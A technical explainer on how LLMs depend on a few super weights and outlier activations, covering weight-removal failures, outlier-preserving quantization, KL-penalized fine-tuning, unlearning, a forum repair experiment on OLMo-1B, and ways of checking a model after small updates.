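The damaged models failed in different ways. With 4,000 weights removed, Qwen3-4B could not complete a function that computes a mean absolute deviation. Depending on the version of the score, it wrote only the quotation marks that open a code comment, repeated the function's heading, or repeated one sentence for more than 2,500 characters. With 8,000 removed, it repeated one character or word endlessly under two versions of the score when given a word problem about splitting $20 equally among four siblings.

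The third version left the model fluent, but it divided the money by three, leaving Greg out, and answered 6 instead of 5. The models with weights removed by magnitude or gradient solved both problems. These are chosen examples, but perplexity would be least likely to reveal this kind of fluent error.

Most of the highest-ranked weights are in the last layers, whereas most super weights are in the first few. In Gemma-3-12B, up to 6,665 of the roughly 24,000 weights removed were in a single layer of 224 million weights. (That is 0.003% of the layer, not 0.0003% as the paper states.) Weights in the last layers act almost directly on the output, so removing them probably causes a different failure from losing a massive activation. The choice of weights may also be specific to the task. Datta and colleagues computed the gradients on the same kind of problems they used for testing, after training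 the models on related data, and don't report perplexity on general text.

### Keeping outliers exact during compression

Compression usually stores each number with fewer bits. Round-to-nearest quantization with 8 bits divides the range from the smallest to the largest number into 255 equal steps and rounds each number to the nearest one. If a token's activations lie between −5 and 5, each step is about 0.04. If one of them is 2,600, each step is about 10, and all the others round to one of two values. The outlier itself is stored accurately because it marks the end of the range.

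Yu and colleagues preserve both the massive activation and the ordinary numbers, whereas clipping would preserve only the ordinary numbers. They replace the massive activation with the median, round everything, and then restore the original value in 16-bit precision. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2 with weights and activations rounded to 8 bits, and the last column shows how much of the increase from rounding their method undid.

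| Model | 16-bit | Plain 8-bit | 8-bit with the massive activation kept | Increase undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 5.68 | 5.83 | 5.74 | 60% |
| Llama-13B | 5.09 | 5.20 | 5.15 | 45% |
| Llama-30B | 4.10 | 4.32 | 4.22 | 45% |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 5.58 | 5.57 | 9% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.25 | 5.32 | 5.31 | 14% |
| OLMo-1B | 10.12 | 10.79 | 10.23 | 84% |
| OLMo-7B | 7.51 | 8.70 | 7.80 | 76% |

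On the first three models, this achieved 71% to 83% of the improvement from SmoothQuant, a method that rescales every activation coordinate using sample data. The benefit was tiny for Mistral-7B, perhaps because its normalization gains already shrink the massive activation. Plain rounding never raised perplexity by more than 16%, so it does far less damage than zeroing a super weight.

Methods that compress weights to 4 bits usually split each matrix into small blocks with separate ranges, so that an outlier reduces precision only in its own block, but each range takes up extra space. Yu and colleagues clipped all the outlier weights, rounded the rest and restored only the super weight. As the blocks grew, accuracy fell less than it did without these changes. Yu and colleagues write of "much larger block sizes" in the abstract, but in a figure caption they write only that block sizes can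 scale "slightly more gracefully". The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of clipping from that of restoring the super weight.

Two established methods protect super weights without searching for them. AWQ, which enlarges important weights before rounding, multiplies Llama-7B's super weight by 12. SqueezeLLM keeps the largest 0.05% of weights in 16-bit precision, about 3.5 million in a model of this size, and these always included the super weights.

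WAG is less clearly useful for compression. Datta and colleagues kept the top-ranked 5% or 10% of weight groups in 16 bits and stored the rest in 4 bits. Averaged over the coding tests, Llama-3.2-3B scored 29.2% with random groups, 29.7% with groups chosen by magnitude, 35.2% with WAG, and 34.8% with an older score that uses second derivatives. The standard error for WAG was 1.6 points, so its result is indistinguishable from the older score's. In Gemma-3-12B, all four methods averaged between 52.3% and 53.3%.

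### Penalizing changes in the outputs

Limiting the number of trained weights doesn't limit how far the outputs change. Training can limit the outputs directly by minimizing

error on the new task + β × KL(old model, new model) on unrelated text

where β sets the strength of the penalty. For small updates, the KL term is the Fisher formula, so a million insensitive weights can move freely while one sensitive weight can hardly move at all.

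Elastic weight consolidation needs less computation because it keeps only the diagonal terms of that formula. It stores one sensitivity per weight and penalizes the square of each weight's change in proportion to that sensitivity. It can penalize harmless changes, such as rescaling two matrices in a way that leaves the outputs unchanged, and it can underestimate the damage when many small changes push in the same direction. The full KL penalty avoids both errors, but it requires the original model's probabilities on the unrelated text and protects the model's behavior only on the kinds of text in that sample.

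ROME includes a form of this penalty. Among all updates that give the subject its new output, the published formula picks the one that changes the matrix's output least on average over the Wikipedia sample. The faulty code, whose edits made models collapse, lacked this property.

The closest comparison between training only some weights and training them all comes from unlearning, which removes chosen material from a model. The usual method, GradDiff, raises the error on the text to forget while training the model to keep its performance on other text. Datta and colleagues applied it either to all layers or only to the 75% that WAG ranked highest. Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.565 for retained abilities when all layers changed and between 0.562 and 0.578 when only the selected ones did. Gemma-3-12B scored 0.532 with all layers and 0.549 to 0.589 with the selected ones, but the standard errors were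 as large as 0.04. Freezing a quarter of the layers made no clear difference to what the models retained, though it made forgetting somewhat more thorough. Nobody seems to have compared a KL penalty with a limit on the number of changed weights at equal success on the new task.

### Repairing a model by matching its old outputs

In an informal experiment posted on a forum, one person used output matching to repair OLMo-1B. The experimenter zeroed one of the model's two published super weights, at row 1764 and column 1710 of a down projection in layer 1. Perplexity on a sample of WikiText-2 rose from 17.4 to 2,884. The experimenter then froze the whole model and trained a single vector, added to row 1764, to reproduce the undamaged model's logits. After 400 steps on a laptop without a graphics processor, perplexity had fallen to 25.2, which reversed about 93% of the increase in loss, measured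 in nats.

The trained vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the original row and was almost three times as long, so it didn't simply restore the missing weight. Its effect was spread over many entries, and keeping only the 16 largest made the result much worse. All the entries in this row write to coordinate 1764, so the vector probably rebuilt a large value there from other intermediate numbers, though the experimenter didn't measure the activation.

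In weight distance, the repaired model is also further from the original than the damaged model is. The largest weight in OLMo-1B is 0.83, so the damage moved the model by at most that much, while the patch has a length of 3.01. But the KL divergence from the original fell from 5.03 to 0.37 nats after the repair. The experiment covers one weight in one small model, took about 16 hours, and has no independent replication.

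### Designs without outliers

Another approach is to train models that never develop the outliers. As described earlier, adding a learned key and value to each attention head prevented them in GPT-2 but not in a Llama-style model. Sun, Canziani and colleagues greatly reduced the spikes with extra normalization or gated attention, without worsening perplexity.

The Alibaba researcher Qiu argues in *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models* that outliers let a model rescale its other coordinates by increasing the norm that normalization divides by. Clipping the outliers while keeping the normalization harmed performance, and removing the normalization eliminated the outliers but made training less stable. Qiu reports that a model can do this rescaling with learned parameters or explicit gates instead, which improves training and makes the model more tolerant of quantization.

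A model that tolerates quantization may still fail when it loses one weight, because rounding makes a small error in almost every number, whereas zeroing a super weight makes one large error. Moving a constant from an activation into a learned parameter could also leave the model as dependent on the new parameter as it was on the old activation. None of these redesigned models seems to have been tested by zeroing weights, so the experiments show that the outliers can be removed but not that removing them makes the model less fragile.

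Some evidence suggests that a model can be fragile even if it doesn't depend on its massive activations. Gemma-3-12B was barely affected when Owen and colleagues set its massive activations to zero, but it lost its ability to solve problems when Datta and colleagues removed two weights per million. Losing its massive activations affected OPT-6.7B just as little, while single bit flips ruined the much smaller OPT-125M. A better test would be to train a standard and a redesigned model on the same data, then apply the spike search, the noise ranking and WAG to both.

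### Checking a model after a small update

Since no ranking finds every sensitive weight, anyone who changes a few weights should compare the model before and after. The comparison that takes the least compute is to run both versions on, say, 500 passages of general text, including code and several languages, and measure the KL divergence between their outputs at each token. The worst passages matter as well as the average, which can understate the harm, as it did when Su and colleagues pruned experts from DeepSeek-R1. A sample of 500 passages also has a 61% chance of missing a fault that affects one passage in 1,000.

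Free generation reveals faults that build up as a model continues its own text. The test is to have both models write a few hundred long answers at normal settings and count how many are empty, stop early or fall into a loop. Empty answers are easy to overlook, but Wesel often got them from Qwen3 after zeroing its super weights. This test misses fluent mistakes, such as dividing Greg's money by three.

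Behavioural tests can catch those mistakes. They should include multi-step problems with checkable answers, questions on the subject of the update, and open-ended questions that might elicit harmful advice. The model should have to write its answers, because a test that only has it rank four options can hide a collapse. Testers should count incoherent answers separately, since the usual misalignment test discards them.

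Tests cover only the situations that someone thought to include, so they will probably miss a fault that appears only after a particular phrase. Moderate losses are also hard to detect with small test sets. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a score of 55% has a standard error of about four percentage points.
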